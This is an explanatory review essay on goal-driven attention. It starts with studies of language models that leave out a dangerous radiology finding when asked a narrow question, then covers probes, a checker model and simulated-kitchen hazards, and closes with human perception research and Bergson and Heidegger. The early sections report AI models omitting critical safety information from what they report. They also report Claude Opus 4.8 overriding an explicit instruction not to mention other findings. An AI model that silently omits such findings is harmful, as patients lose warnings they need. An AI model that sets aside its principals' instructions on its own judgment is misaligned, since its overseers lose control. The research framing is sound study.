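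The two language models that judged the responses read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they could have missed a warning near the end. Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read the full responses. The two OpenAI models now reported the dangerous finding in 19 to 20 percent of texts, about twice the earlier rate but still low. Across all four models, 91 percent of the responses contained the requested work-up, so a general failure to do the task doesn't explain the omissions.

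The effect was weaker in 36 texts about driving. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still reported another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58 to 97 percent of cases. Shin suggests that these hazards stand out more than the radiology findings.

### Counting ribs

For the picture test, Shin added a small yellow star or a translucent disc to the lung area of 12 chest images. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table shows the results for the star and how often each model reported an artificial object in images that had none.

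| Model | Star reported, open description (%) | Star reported, counting ribs (%) | False claims, open description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 50 | 0 |

Some of GPT-4o's 96 percent may be lucky guesses, since it reported an object in about a third of the pictures without one. But guessing can't explain the overall pattern. If the models mentioned objects at random, they would sometimes report one while counting and leave it out while describing the same picture. In the chest X-rays, no model did this with either object.

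Two of the 12 pictures were duplicates of others, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. When Shin removed these, every difference stayed in the same direction, but the smallest effects, for the disc in the two Claude models, were no longer all statistically significant.

### More questions and fewer omissions

People tend to miss more unexpected objects when their main task is harder. In another of Shin's experiments, some models showed the opposite pattern. When asked no specific questions about the nodule, the models reported the dangerous finding in all 24 texts. A single question reduced the reporting rate to nearly zero. With three questions, Haiku's rate rose to 88 percent, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero.

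The average response also grew, from 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions, since a short answer to a narrow question has little room for anything else. This is plausible, but the number of questions and the length of the answer increased together. Asking a single question that requires a long answer would help separate their effects.

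*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) provides more evidence against a human-like limit on capacity. In it, GPT-5.5 and a Claude model counted letters in increasingly full displays. A searcher with limited capacity should miss more letters as the display fills up. Neither model clearly tended to undercount, and both generated more reasoning text for the fuller displays.

### Is this blindness or obedience?

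The instruction to mention nothing except the nodule tests whether a model follows instructions. A model that does will leave out the second finding even if it registered it, so the rates of zero are not evidence about attention. The request for a detailed work-up provides better evidence because it doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. A radiologist who received such a request would surely still be expected to mention a tension pneumothorax.

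A sceptic could object that the models are just following instructions here too, since the user asked about the nodule and got an answer about the nodule. Shin replies that the same is true of people, who miss the gorilla because the experimenter told them to count passes. On this view, following an instruction is how both people and models acquire an attentional set, so it can't be a rival explanation. Shin also cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

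The reply is right that a task causes the omission in both cases, but the omissions differ in kind. When researchers ask people about the gorilla, some say they didn't see it. No one asked Shin's models about the star. The models' outputs leave out the star just as the answer "15" from someone counting passes leaves out the gorilla, and that answer alone doesn't show that the person failed to see it.

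Asking the models afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either. The picture is still in a model's input, so the model can process it again in light of the new question, while a person has to rely on memory. Shin accepts that the mechanism probably differs from the human one and claims only a similarity in what models and people report. That claim is well supported for these models, but "inattentional" also suggests a lack of attention, which the experiments can't show.

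Shin also gave 24 of the texts to three flagship models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9 percent of them under the narrow instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, but it often reached its output limit while reasoning and returned nothing, so only 9 comparisons were usable for the work-up request.

Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported the dangerous finding despite the narrow task, at rates between 83 and 96 percent. In a further test, the instruction forbade mentioning any finding outside the task or any safety warning, and said that doing so would count as a failure. Opus still reported the dangerous finding in 96 percent of the texts. One response introduced the pneumothorax as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

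This contrast fits a difference in priorities better than a difference in attention. Opus responded to the narrow request and overrode it, so it may differ in how much weight its training gave to warning people of danger. Shin suggests something similar, but testing it would require access to the companies' training methods.

### Did the model encode what it left out?

A model can encode a finding in its hidden states and still leave it out of its answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report cases where this almost certainly happened. They gave models requests that didn't fit the picture, for example because the object they asked about was missing or two facts on a web page contradicted each other. When asked to reason in writing before answering, GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning 41 percent of the time but in its answer only 18 percent of the time.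 OpenAI's o3 had a gap of about 15 percentage points, while four smaller open models had almost none.

o3 pointed out problems in 31 percent of cases when it wasn't prompted to look for them. When Yan and colleagues asked it a direct yes-or-no question, it was right 83 percent of the time. That comparison overstates the difference, because guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Cases where the model's reasoning describes a problem that its answer omits are stronger evidence, since a model can hardly describe a problem it hasn't noticed.

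Researchers face the same difficulty with people. *Jurassic Mark* (2021) describes an eye-tracking study in which people who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it. Shin also cites *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people who miss an object retain some sensitivity to its features.

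In a model with a causal mask, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A narrow instruction placed after the radiology text therefore can't stop the model from encoding the finding, so any omission must arise after the model has encoded the text. An instruction placed before the text could change how the model encodes it, as a question can change how a model encodes image tokens.

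To find out what happens in that case, a researcher needs a model whose internals are accessible. Shin used all seven models through the companies' online interfaces and so couldn't measure their hidden states. With such access, the researcher could pair each text with a copy in which a harmless sentence replaces the dangerous finding, and run both under the open instruction and the work-up request. The researcher would then train a separate probe for each instruction to distinguish the two texts from the hidden states at the tokens of the replaced sentence and at the tokens where the model writes its answer.

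| Where the probe succeeds under the work-up request | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At neither place | The instruction has stopped the model from encoding the finding in a form the probe can read |
| Only at the sentence itself | The model encodes the finding but doesn't carry it forward to the answer |
| At both places | The finding reaches the answer stage, and the model leaves it out there |

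Only the first result would resemble blindness in the ordinary sense. The researcher would still have to check that the model uses the information the probe detects, by patching hidden states from the open run into the work-up run and seeing whether the answer then mentions the finding.

### A second model that checks the first

Whatever the cause, Shin found that a second model could catch the omissions in the radiology reports. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each of 24 texts and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original text and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 similar texts without a second dangerous finding, it raised 3 false alarms but never invented an acute finding.

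This result was fairly predictable, since Sonnet had already reported almost every dangerous finding when the instruction was open. The second pass works because it repeats the open question. It might help less where the danger is hard to see, or where the model has to act on the warning.

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated kitchens. A model had to choose each next step of a household task, such as washing a knife, and deal with any hazard along the way, such as a phone in the sink. Given a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5 percent of the hazards when asked to look for them, but took the correct action against only 60.1 percent during the task. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the figures were 57.2 and 19.7 percent.

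The models had reason to expect these hazards, since the instructions included an example of removing one. They also had to choose exactly the right corrective action, so some failures may be planning errors. When Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave Qwen the findings of a separate safety judge, Qwen's success rate rose to 32.5 percent, still well below the rate at which it could identify the hazards.

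### Would the gap appear in newer models and real cases?

No one seems to have independently replicated Shin's experiments yet or tested newer models. The seven models that Shin used are all behind the current frontier, and GPT-4o, which had some of the largest gaps, is among the oldest. Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the rest, so it is risky to assume that newer models behave like it or like the others.

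The study is a single-author preprint. Two language models judged the responses, with only spot checks by Shin. The models agreed closely, but no radiologist reviewed their decisions. The 64 texts also share a small set of components, so they provide less independent evidence than 64 unrelated texts would. When Shin allowed for this, the 95 percent interval around GPT-4o's rate of 8 percent widened from 2–14 to 0–23 percent, which is still far below its rate under the open instruction.

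Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MixRea*, also claim to find inattentional blindness, in 21 language models. Each multiple-choice item required the model to combine an explicit question with a hint in a story, and the models ignored the hint in 9 to 21 percent of cases. But they didn't check that a model could use the same hint when asked about it directly, so some of these failures may be ordinary reasoning errors.

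That check matters because models also leave things out when nobody has narrowed the task. In *CLIMB* (2026), models that questioned simulated patients with up to four conditions at once almost never named all four. In *ClinEdge* (2026), medical experts recorded failures such as scan descriptions that mentioned the conspicuous findings but omitted the decisive ones.

Shin ran a small pilot on chest X-rays with real findings. One model reported an enlarged heart when asked for an open description but left it out when asked to count ribs. However, the judges disagreed and the models refused requests too often for the pilot to give a reliable estimate. A better test would use scans in which radiologists had already marked several findings.

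A further study could give physicians Shin's texts, with the same request for a work-up of the nodule, to see whether they leave out the second danger as often as the models do. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) has already asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*.

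## Do people's goals change what they perceive, or only what they attend to?

When people miss the gorilla because they are counting passes, their task has affected what they report. This could happen in at least three ways. A goal could direct people's eyes and attention, so they take in some parts of a scene and miss others. It could change how the brain represents something they are attending to. Or it could change how that thing looks to them, for example by making a hill look steeper to someone about to climb it. Good evidence for one of these claims may not settle the other two.

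### Where the eyes go

The best-known evidence that goals direct the eyes comes from the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus. He recorded people's eye movements as they viewed Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, in which a man returns to his family from exile. According to *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems*, viewers looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when Yarbus asked how wealthy the family was, and at the faces when he asked how old the people were.

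Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people, who each viewed the painting seven times, with a different task each time, for as long as they liked. Because some people look for much longer than others, the researchers compared shares of viewing time instead of totals. One person looked at the painting for 18 seconds and another with the same task looked for less than 5, but both spent about 47 percent of that time on the visitor and 30 percent on the other people.

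When told just to look carefully, people spent about a third of their time on the background, which fills more than half of the painting. They looked mainly at the children when they had to guess what the family had been doing before the visitor arrived, and mainly at the visitor when they had to estimate how long he had been away.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting could explain some of the differences. But it can't easily explain why people looked at the furniture in the fourth and sixth tasks and almost ignored it in the third, fifth and seventh, which concerned ages, clothes and the visitor's absence.

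The task seems to affect where people look more than how long each look lasts. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of eye movements in scenes, describes a replication by Castelhano and colleagues in which where people looked varied with the task, but the length of individual fixations did not.

None of this shows that the brain processes the same input differently. Someone who looks at the faces gets a sharper image of them, so the question has changed the input. A vision-language model, by contrast, usually receives the same picture whatever the question.

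### Preparing to grasp

Bekkering and Neggers (2002), in *Visual Search Is Modulated by Action Intentions*, avoided this problem by counting only where people looked first. People searched for an object with a particular colour and orientation among other objects, then pointed at or grasped it. The image on the retina doesn't depend on the intended action until the eyes move, so any difference in the first eye movement must come from how people process that image.

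People made fewer first eye movements to objects with the wrong orientation when they were about to grasp than when they were about to point. They made the same number to objects with the wrong colour in both conditions. Orientation matters for shaping the hand around an object but not for pointing at it, and colour matters for neither. If people were simply more careful before grasping, they would presumably have made fewer errors of both kinds, and they did not take longer to begin.

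Later experiments found similar effects with other features. *Action Intentions Modulate Allocation of Visual Attention* reports that preparing to grasp helped people search for an object that differed in size, while preparing to point helped them search for one that differed in brightness. Both effects appeared only when the display contained a target. They disappeared when people saw the same pictures of hand movements but didn't have to prepare a movement, so the pictures alone can't have caused them. *Grasping Preparation Enhances Orientation Change Detection* found that people are also better at noticing a change in orientation when they are preparing to grasp.

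According to *intentional weighting*, such results occur because preparing an action gives more weight to a whole dimension, such as size, and not just to one value of it, such as "large". This resembles the reweighting robot in the two-block example, whose goal multiplies a feature's influence whichever side the block is on.

A goal can also affect which of several suitable objects people choose. In *Picking the right piece*, Kuhn, Tünnermann and Schubö (2025) asked 24 people to pick up LEGO bricks of a given colour and then collect, sort or pile them. People picked a large brick first 89 percent of the time when piling, 84 percent when collecting and 82 percent when sorting. They also reached further for large bricks when piling. The differences are small, perhaps because ten of the 24 people put their bricks in the piling area without making a pile. These choices may also reflect planning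 more than perception.

### Leaving things out of a plan

Attention can also be selective when a person has plenty of time to see everything. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) argue that people plan with a simplified model of their task, called a construal. In their theory, *value-guided construal*, people choose this model by weighing how good a plan it leads to against the effort of keeping more details in mind.

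In the experiments, people moved a dot through a maze to a goal. A construal c is the set of obstacles that the person takes into account, and its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". The plan π_c is the best one for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c, and U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real maze, where each step lowers U by 1. The cost C(c) is the number of obstacles in c.

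Suppose three corridors of 6, 8 and 10 steps lead from the start to the goal. Obstacle 1 blocks the shortest corridor, obstacle 2 blocks the middle one, and obstacle 3 stands off to one side. Someone who leaves out obstacle 1 will choose the shortest corridor and keep pushing against the obstacle. Ho and colleagues discount the future by 1 percent per step, so pushing forever counts as 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. The table ignores this discount for the route that reaches the goal.

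| Obstacles in the construal | Planned route | U | C | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 steps, blocked | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | 8 steps, blocked | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 steps, clear | −10 | 2 | −12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 steps, clear | −10 | 3 | −13 |

The best construal includes obstacles 1 and 2, even though the person never goes near either. Adding obstacle 3 takes more effort without improving the plan.

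If the goal is moved to the far side of obstacle 3, that obstacle blocks the direct route of 4 steps, a detour takes 6, and obstacles 1 and 2 block neither route. The construal with obstacle 3 alone has a value of −6 − 1 = −7, while the one with all three has a value of −9. The obstacles are the same, but a person with the new goal should ignore the two that mattered before.

The theory allows for some randomness in the choice, with probabilities

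P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / 0.1)

A difference of 1 in value therefore makes the better construal e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely. For most obstacles, the theory predicts that people will include them either almost always or almost never.

### Do people remember the obstacles that mattered?

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's predicted probability that people would include an obstacle in their planning. The pattern was similar when the obstacles disappeared at the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

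Such ratings depend on how well people can judge their earlier awareness, so Ho and colleagues also used a stricter test. They showed 78 people two possible positions and asked which one had contained an obstacle. The mazes for this test included obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route, like obstacles 1 and 2 in the example. The theory predicted both how accurately people remembered an obstacle and how confident they were.

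People might remember an obstacle because it is conspicuous or because they passed it, so Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, 88 new people saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but they had to press a key when a red dot appeared. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an original participant's route, so they did not need to plan.

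The theory still predicted the planners' answers after the researchers adjusted for both sets of control answers. The theory's coefficient for accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but its coefficients for confidence and awareness fell by more than 60 percent. Much of the pattern in the awareness ratings seems to come from how the mazes looked or from following the route, so the memory test is better evidence for the theory.

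The red-dot experiment is also the closest Ho and colleagues came to changing the goal while keeping the scene fixed. In the planning experiments, the start, goal and obstacles all changed from one maze to the next. Moving only the goal, as in the example with obstacle 3, would test more directly whether people drop an obstacle from their mental representation of the maze once it stops mattering.

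### Rival explanations

Greater awareness of some obstacles could be a by-product of planning rather than a way of making it easier. If people plan by imagining one route after another in the full maze, they will encounter some obstacles more often than others, and could become more aware of those obstacles without ever simplifying the maze.

Ho and colleagues tested ten alternative predictors. Two came from search algorithms of this kind, which mostly encounter obstacles near the start and in dead ends that look promising. Two came from the successor representation, a way of describing each place by the places that usually follow it. The other six were simpler measures, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the person's route.

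They put all ten into one statistical model with a version of value-guided construal in which people can revise their construal as they plan. For each of the nine measures of memory and attention, they removed one predictor at a time and recorded how much worse the fit became. Removing value-guided construal always worsened the fit the most or second most.

In two further experiments, an obstacle was visible only while the person held the mouse pointer over it. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them. This supports the idea that selection happens during planning and not only later in memory, although people who choose what to uncover are also choosing their input.

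The theory describes the best construal but not how anyone finds it. Ho and colleagues found it by working out a plan for every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles give 128 sets, so this takes far more work than solving the maze once. They don't claim that people do anything similar, and people probably rely on rules of thumb to find good construals with less effort.

Spatial attention may supply one such rule. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the maze data and found that people who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, even after controlling for each obstacle's relevance under the theory. Value-guided construal doesn't predict this, but it makes sense if people attend to a region of the maze and take in whatever is there. People also came closer to the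 ideal construal when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze. In a new experiment with the same kind of task, the researchers told people to keep their eyes on the centre and tracked their eye movements. The neighbour effect reappeared, so attention can do some of the selecting without eye movements.

The strength of this effect varied a lot between people. *Feature attention during learning and generalization* reports similar variation in category-learning experiments. Some people relied mainly on the features that had been useful for their goal during learning, while others learned what the members of each category had in common, including features they didn't need. An average over many people can therefore hide how much less goals direct some people's attention than others'.

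### Inferring attention from behaviour

If goals and habits determine what people attend to, it might be possible to work backward from their actions to their attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, extend value-guided construal for this purpose. They add a term for a person's habits of attention:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) + H(c))

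In the simplest driving task, H(c) adds a weight λ for every object of a given kind in the construal. A driver from a warm place might have a weight of −10 for ice. This driver has an even chance of representing a patch of ice only if doing so improves the expected outcome by 11, with 10 needed to overcome the habit and 1 to offset the usual penalty for representing an object. A simulated driver with this weight drove over one patch of ice but avoided another. With a weight of −100, it drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

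To estimate the weights, the method asks which values would make the observed behaviour most likely, adding up over all the construals that the driver might have had:

λ* = argmax Σ_c P(actions | c) P(c | λ)

Suppose a driver who takes the ice into account crosses it on 5 percent of trips, and one who ignores it crosses it on 95 percent. If somebody crosses the ice on 59 of 100 trips, the best estimate is that they ignored it on 60 percent of trips, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The next step is to find the weights that would produce this rate.

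Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but did worse with parked cars. Hitting one is so serious that almost any driver will take it into account, so a habit of ignoring parked cars has little effect on behaviour. In a more realistic simulator with traffic from recorded road scenes, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving to recover a driver's weights.

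The usual alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people see everything and infers what they want. It would conclude that the driver on the ice likes ice, or at least doesn't mind it. In a scene where the simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, the best explanation of this kind predicted that the driver would behave more erratically and cross mainly the first patch.

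Banerjee and colleagues' method has the opposite limitation, because it assumes that the researcher already knows what the driver wants. With real people, researchers usually know neither what a person wants nor what they noticed, and many actions could mean either that the person didn't notice something or that they didn't care about it. So far the method has only recovered the attention of simulated drivers that follow the theory exactly. Testing it on people would require an independent measure of what they noticed, such as the memory test for obstacles.

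### Does the brain respond differently to the same image?

Recordings of brain activity can show whether a goal also changes how the brain processes the same visual input. The cleanest evidence comes from single neurons. Treue and Martínez-Trujillo (1999) recorded neurons in area MT of monkeys, a part of the visual cortex where each neuron responds most strongly to one direction of motion, called its preferred direction. The monkeys kept their eyes still and attended to moving dots on one side of the screen, while each recorded neuron responded to dots on the other side. The neuron responded more strongly when the attended dots moved in its preferred direction than when they moved in the opposite direction, although the dots it was responding to had not changed.

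The effect was close to multiplying the neuron's response by a constant, and the neuron's preferred direction did not change. In the terms used for networks, this is recoding by a factor like a(g).

Brain imaging shows similar effects in people. O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher (1999) showed people a transparent face on top of a house, with one of the two moving. An area that responds to faces was more active when people attended to the face, and an area that responds to places was more active when they attended to the house. When people attended only to the motion, the response to the moving object also increased. So the brain enhanced a feature because it belonged to the same object as the motion, even though the feature had no use in the task.

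In a study by Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013), people searched films for either humans or vehicles. Many places in the brain changed which categories they responded to, shifting towards the target and things related to it. This happened even in parts of the films that contained no target, so the shift can't just be a response to finding one.

The effects of goals on perception may come late. Hebart and colleagues (2018) measured brain activity while people saw the same objects under different tasks. Each task strengthened brain responses to the object features it required, but only some time after the object appeared, and the overall pattern of responses to the objects changed little.

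Hansen, Greene and Kris (2026), in *How does the human brain select and combine features over time*, used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity as they viewed 78 everyday scenes, either to find a path through them or to find somewhere to sit. They then trained an artificial network to identify each person's task from the image and the brain data, and it was right 89.7 percent of the time. Information about objects helped most to identify the walking task, while texture and possibilities for action helped most with the sitting task. The regions of each scene that the network relied on matched those that people marked as relevant, and the match was best for brain activity more than 250 milliseconds after the scene appeared.

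The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping the thought "find a seat" in mind may change a person's brain activity whatever the picture shows, and a network could learn to detect that change. The change would be a constant shift, like the term c(g) in the additive robot. The differences between features are more informative, but they depend on how the artificial network divided up the brain data. The study is also so far only a conference abstract.

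The recordings are strong evidence that goals change how the brain represents what people see, though not to the same extent everywhere. In the monkeys that Mante and colleagues trained to judge colour or motion, the motion signal in the prefrontal cortex was about as large when motion was irrelevant as when it was relevant. An animal can therefore use both recoding and late selection. A stronger response in the visual cortex also doesn't establish that anything looks different to the person or the monkey.

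### What would count as seeing differently?

Philosophers use the term *cognitive penetration* for cases in which a person's beliefs or goals change perceptual processing itself, in a way that makes sense given what they believe or want. Many doubt that this happens. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Pylyshyn (1999) argued that such knowledge generally does not affect early vision.

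An effect counts as cognitive penetration in the strict sense only if it remains when the light reaching the eyes is the same and the person attends to the same thing. This excludes trivial cases, such as when someone shuts their eyes to avoid seeing a frightening scene in a film.

The best-known evidence for such effects comes from research on *action-specific perception*, the theory that people see their surroundings in terms of their ability to act. Bhalla and Proffitt (1999) found that people judged hills to be steeper when they wore a heavy backpack. Witt and Proffitt (2005) asked softball players after a game to choose the circle that matched the size of the ball, and those who had batted better chose larger circles. Tennis players judged the ball to be slower when they had returned it successfully.

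Most of these findings are about ability, not goals, since a backpack makes a hill harder to climb whether or not the wearer wants to climb it. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2004) tested the role of intention more directly. People threw a heavy ball at a target and then judged how far away the target was. The effort of throwing increased their estimates if they expected to throw again, but not if they expected to walk to the target.

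Woods, Philbeck and Danoff (2009) tried to replicate several effects of effort on distance judgments. They found none when they asked people how far away the target looked or really was, but they did find an effect when they told people to take non-visual factors into account. This suggests that when effort changes what people say about a distance, it does so by changing how they understand the question.

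### Judgement, demand and attention

In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) reviewed the evidence for such effects and argued that none of it was convincing. Several of their objections apply to the action-specific findings.

Many experiments measure judgement rather than perception. A person with a heavy backpack may see the same hill as everyone else but call it steeper because they are thinking about the climb. When softball players picked a circle to match the size of the ball, they chose from memory, so success may have changed how they remembered the ball rather than how it looked in the air.

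Firestone and Scholl devised a test for some of these cases. Earlier researchers had found that people judged a doorway-like gap to be narrower when they held a wide rod across their body. Suppose the rod really makes gaps look 10 percent narrower. A 100-centimetre gap then looks 90 centimetres wide, and someone who matches it with a measuring tape will set the tape to 90. But if they match it by adjusting a second gap, the rod should make that gap look 10 percent narrower too, so they should set it to 100 centimetres and the effect should disappear.

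When Firestone and Scholl (2014) ran the experiment with a second gap, the effect remained. If the rod changed how gaps look, it should have changed both gaps equally and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect therefore probably has another source, such as people's guesses about what the experimenter wanted. A defender of the theory might reply that the rod affects only gaps that a person is thinking of walking through, and that people weren't thinking of walking through the second one. That reply would save the perceptual explanation only if the theory can predict which gaps the rod affects.

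Participants' guesses about the purpose of an experiment, known as task demand, can affect their answers. If a researcher hands someone a heavy backpack for no apparent reason and then asks how steep a slope is, that person can easily guess the purpose. Durgin and colleagues (2009) told some people that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles. These people judged the slope to be no steeper than people without a backpack did, although their backpack was just as heavy as the unexplained one.

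In a more philosophical objection, Firestone and Scholl compare a shift of attention to an eye movement. A person's goal can cause either, and both change the input to perception, but neither shows that the goal affects how perception processes that input. On this view, Bekkering and Neggers's result and the recordings from area MT are compatible with a visual system whose processing is unaffected by beliefs and goals.

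### How much of the case survives?

Witt and her colleagues replied with an experiment that, in their view, avoids all of these objections. People played a computer game like Pong and judged the ball's speed straight away. The same ball seemed faster to them when they had a smaller paddle. This is harder to dismiss than the backpack result. But a smaller paddle may also change how closely people follow the ball with their eyes, and objects tend to look slower when the eyes follow them. The paddle's size also affects the player's ability, while the goal of blocking the ball stays the same.

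Wu (2017) answers the objection about attention by arguing that an intention penetrates vision when it changes the visual system's computations through attention, and that there is no benefit in withholding the term. The comparison with eye movements is weak for attention to a feature, because moving the eyes changes the light that reaches them, whereas the neurons in area MT responded differently to the same light from the same place. If attention works inside the visual system, it is odd to describe it as a change in the input to that system. Firestone and Scholl could still say that attention only strengthens some signals and doesn't make people see what they want or believe. The disagreement is then mostly about how much the term "cognitive penetration" should cover.

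Attention may change how things look. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) briefly showed people two striped patches and asked them about the one with the higher contrast. A cue that drew attention to one patch made people more likely to choose it, as if its contrast had increased. Liu, Abrams and Carrasco (2009) found a similar effect when people directed their attention voluntarily, as they might when pursuing a goal.

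Even this result is open to the objection about judgement, because attention might make people favour a patch without changing its appearance. Schneider and Komlos (2008) asked people whether the two patches had the same contrast, a question that gives no reason to favour either, and found no change in appearance. Carrasco's group later reported that this question also reveals the effect but is less sensitive to it.

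The best evidence that goals change how things look is for small changes in properties such as contrast, probably through attention. There is no comparable evidence that intending to climb a hill makes it look steeper when attention is held constant. The maze experiments don't settle the question either, because an obstacle that people forget a few seconds later may have looked exactly like the ones they remember.

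## Do practical purposes make us perceive things as objects of use?

The experiments with hills and backpacks tested whether people's circumstances change how steep a slope looks. Nobody doubts that people can see slopes, but several philosophers and psychologists have made the more surprising claim that people also perceive what things are good for. On this view, a chair looks like something to sit on, without people having to infer this from its height and flat top.

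Suppose a stone lies on the floor of a shed. It just fits in the hand and has one flat side. One person wants to drive in a nail and has no hammer. Another wants to stop the door from blowing shut. They have the same build and the same view of the stone. Does the first perceive something to hammer with, and the second something to hold the door open with?

### Abilities, practices and purposes

Practical life could shape perception through a person's bodily abilities, standing practices, or current purpose. An adult can pick up the stone in one hand and a toddler can't, so they might perceive it differently even if neither wants to use it. Standing practices are the ways of doing things that people share and keep up for years. Someone from a place where homes have curtains instead of doors might never perceive a stone as a doorstop, however strong their hands are. The two people in the shed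 differ only in their current purpose, and one of those purposes ends as soon as the nail is in.

These claims are easy to confuse. Even if perception depends on having hands, it doesn't follow that it also depends on what the perceiver wants, such as a hammer.

### Bergson: perception leaves out what we can't use

In *Matter and Memory* (1896), the French philosopher Henri Bergson thinks that perception is directed towards action. He rejects the assumption, which he finds in both realists and idealists, that it is mainly a way of knowing. The body, as he describes it, is one material thing among others, but it can respond to what reaches it in more than one way. The objects around it "reflect its possible action upon them". Nearby objects stand out from one another according to how easily the body can touch and move them, while distant ones merge into a uniform background.

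Bergson supports this with a thought experiment. He imagines cutting all the nerves that carry signals from the senses towards the brain and spinal cord. The rest of the universe and most of the body stay the same, yet perception vanishes. The cut has only stopped the body from drawing from its surroundings the movement it needs to act on them. Bergson concludes that perception must have been a display of the body's possible actions.

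The experiment establishes that perception needs an incoming signal, which every theory accepts, but it doesn't show that perception displays possible actions. Cutting the cable between a camera and a screen also makes the picture vanish and leaves the rest of the world much as it was, and this doesn't show that the picture displayed possible actions.

Bergson's argument from anatomy is better. In a reflex, a stimulus travels to the spinal cord and comes back as a fixed movement. In the brain, it can leave by many paths or be delayed. Bergson compares the brain to a telephone exchange, which connects calls or delays them and adds nothing to what it receives. He also proposes a law that links perception to choice. A simple animal that has to react at once perceives little beyond what it touches, whereas an animal that can wait and choose perceives things further away. He argues that if the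 nervous system developed throughout as an organ of action, then perception developed for action too.

But this argument is about what perception is for, which doesn't settle what it represents. A system that guides action might do so best by recording shapes and distances accurately and leaving a later process to work out how things can be used. A map, for example, helps people get to places by showing where the roads and rivers are.

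Bergson's most distinctive claim is that perceiving adds nothing to an object and only discards "what has no interest for our needs, or more generally for our functions". "Needs" and "functions" lead to different results for the stone. If perception selects by function, the two people in the shed perceive the same stone, because their bodies have the same functions, but if it selects by need, they may not. The arguments from nerves and distance concern what a body can do, so they support the first reading.

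Even on the other reading, subtraction doesn't seem to be enough. If we take away everything that doesn't matter for driving in a nail, we are left with a hard object of a certain size, but not with the fact that it would serve as a hammer. Bergson admits that perception without memory is a simplification he adopts for the sake of the argument, and that real perception is full of memories. A memory of hammering could supply the use, but then the perceiver would be adding something to what is there.

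### Heidegger: a hammer needs nails, boards and a roof

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argues that people in daily life first encounter equipment rather than bare things. Equipment includes tools, pens, shoes and even rooms, since people encounter a room as a place to live in rather than as a space between four walls. In his account, each piece of equipment is essentially "in order to" do something, and it is equipment only in relation to other equipment. A pen, for example, belongs with ink, paper, a table and a lamp.

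He traces these relations outward from a hammer. The hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, and that is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of sheltering people. Heidegger says the series ends there, because shelter is for the sake of a way in which people can exist, not for some further use. He calls this last link a "for-the-sake-of-which". The glossary *Some Terminology in Being and Time* warns against reading this as a goal that somebody could complete, and its examples are being a student and being a mother. So the hammer's place in the series ultimately depends on a way of living, which lasts much longer than anyone's wish to drive in a particular nail. Of the three possible influences, Heidegger's account relies mostly on standing practices.

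Heidegger calls the kind of being that equipment has in use *readiness-to-hand*, and the kind that a thing has when someone merely observes it *presence-at-hand*. A carpenter in the middle of a job attends to the shelf rather than the hammer, which, as Heidegger puts it, has to withdraw in order to be properly ready-to-hand. The carpenter still keeps track of what suits the job, through a kind of sight specific to such work, which Heidegger calls circumspection. In a later passage, excerpted on the website For Work / Against Work, he gives the example of a heavy hammer. The hammer can be too heavy for someone at work, but when someone considers it as a body with mass, it only has a weight, because there is no longer anything it could be too heavy for.

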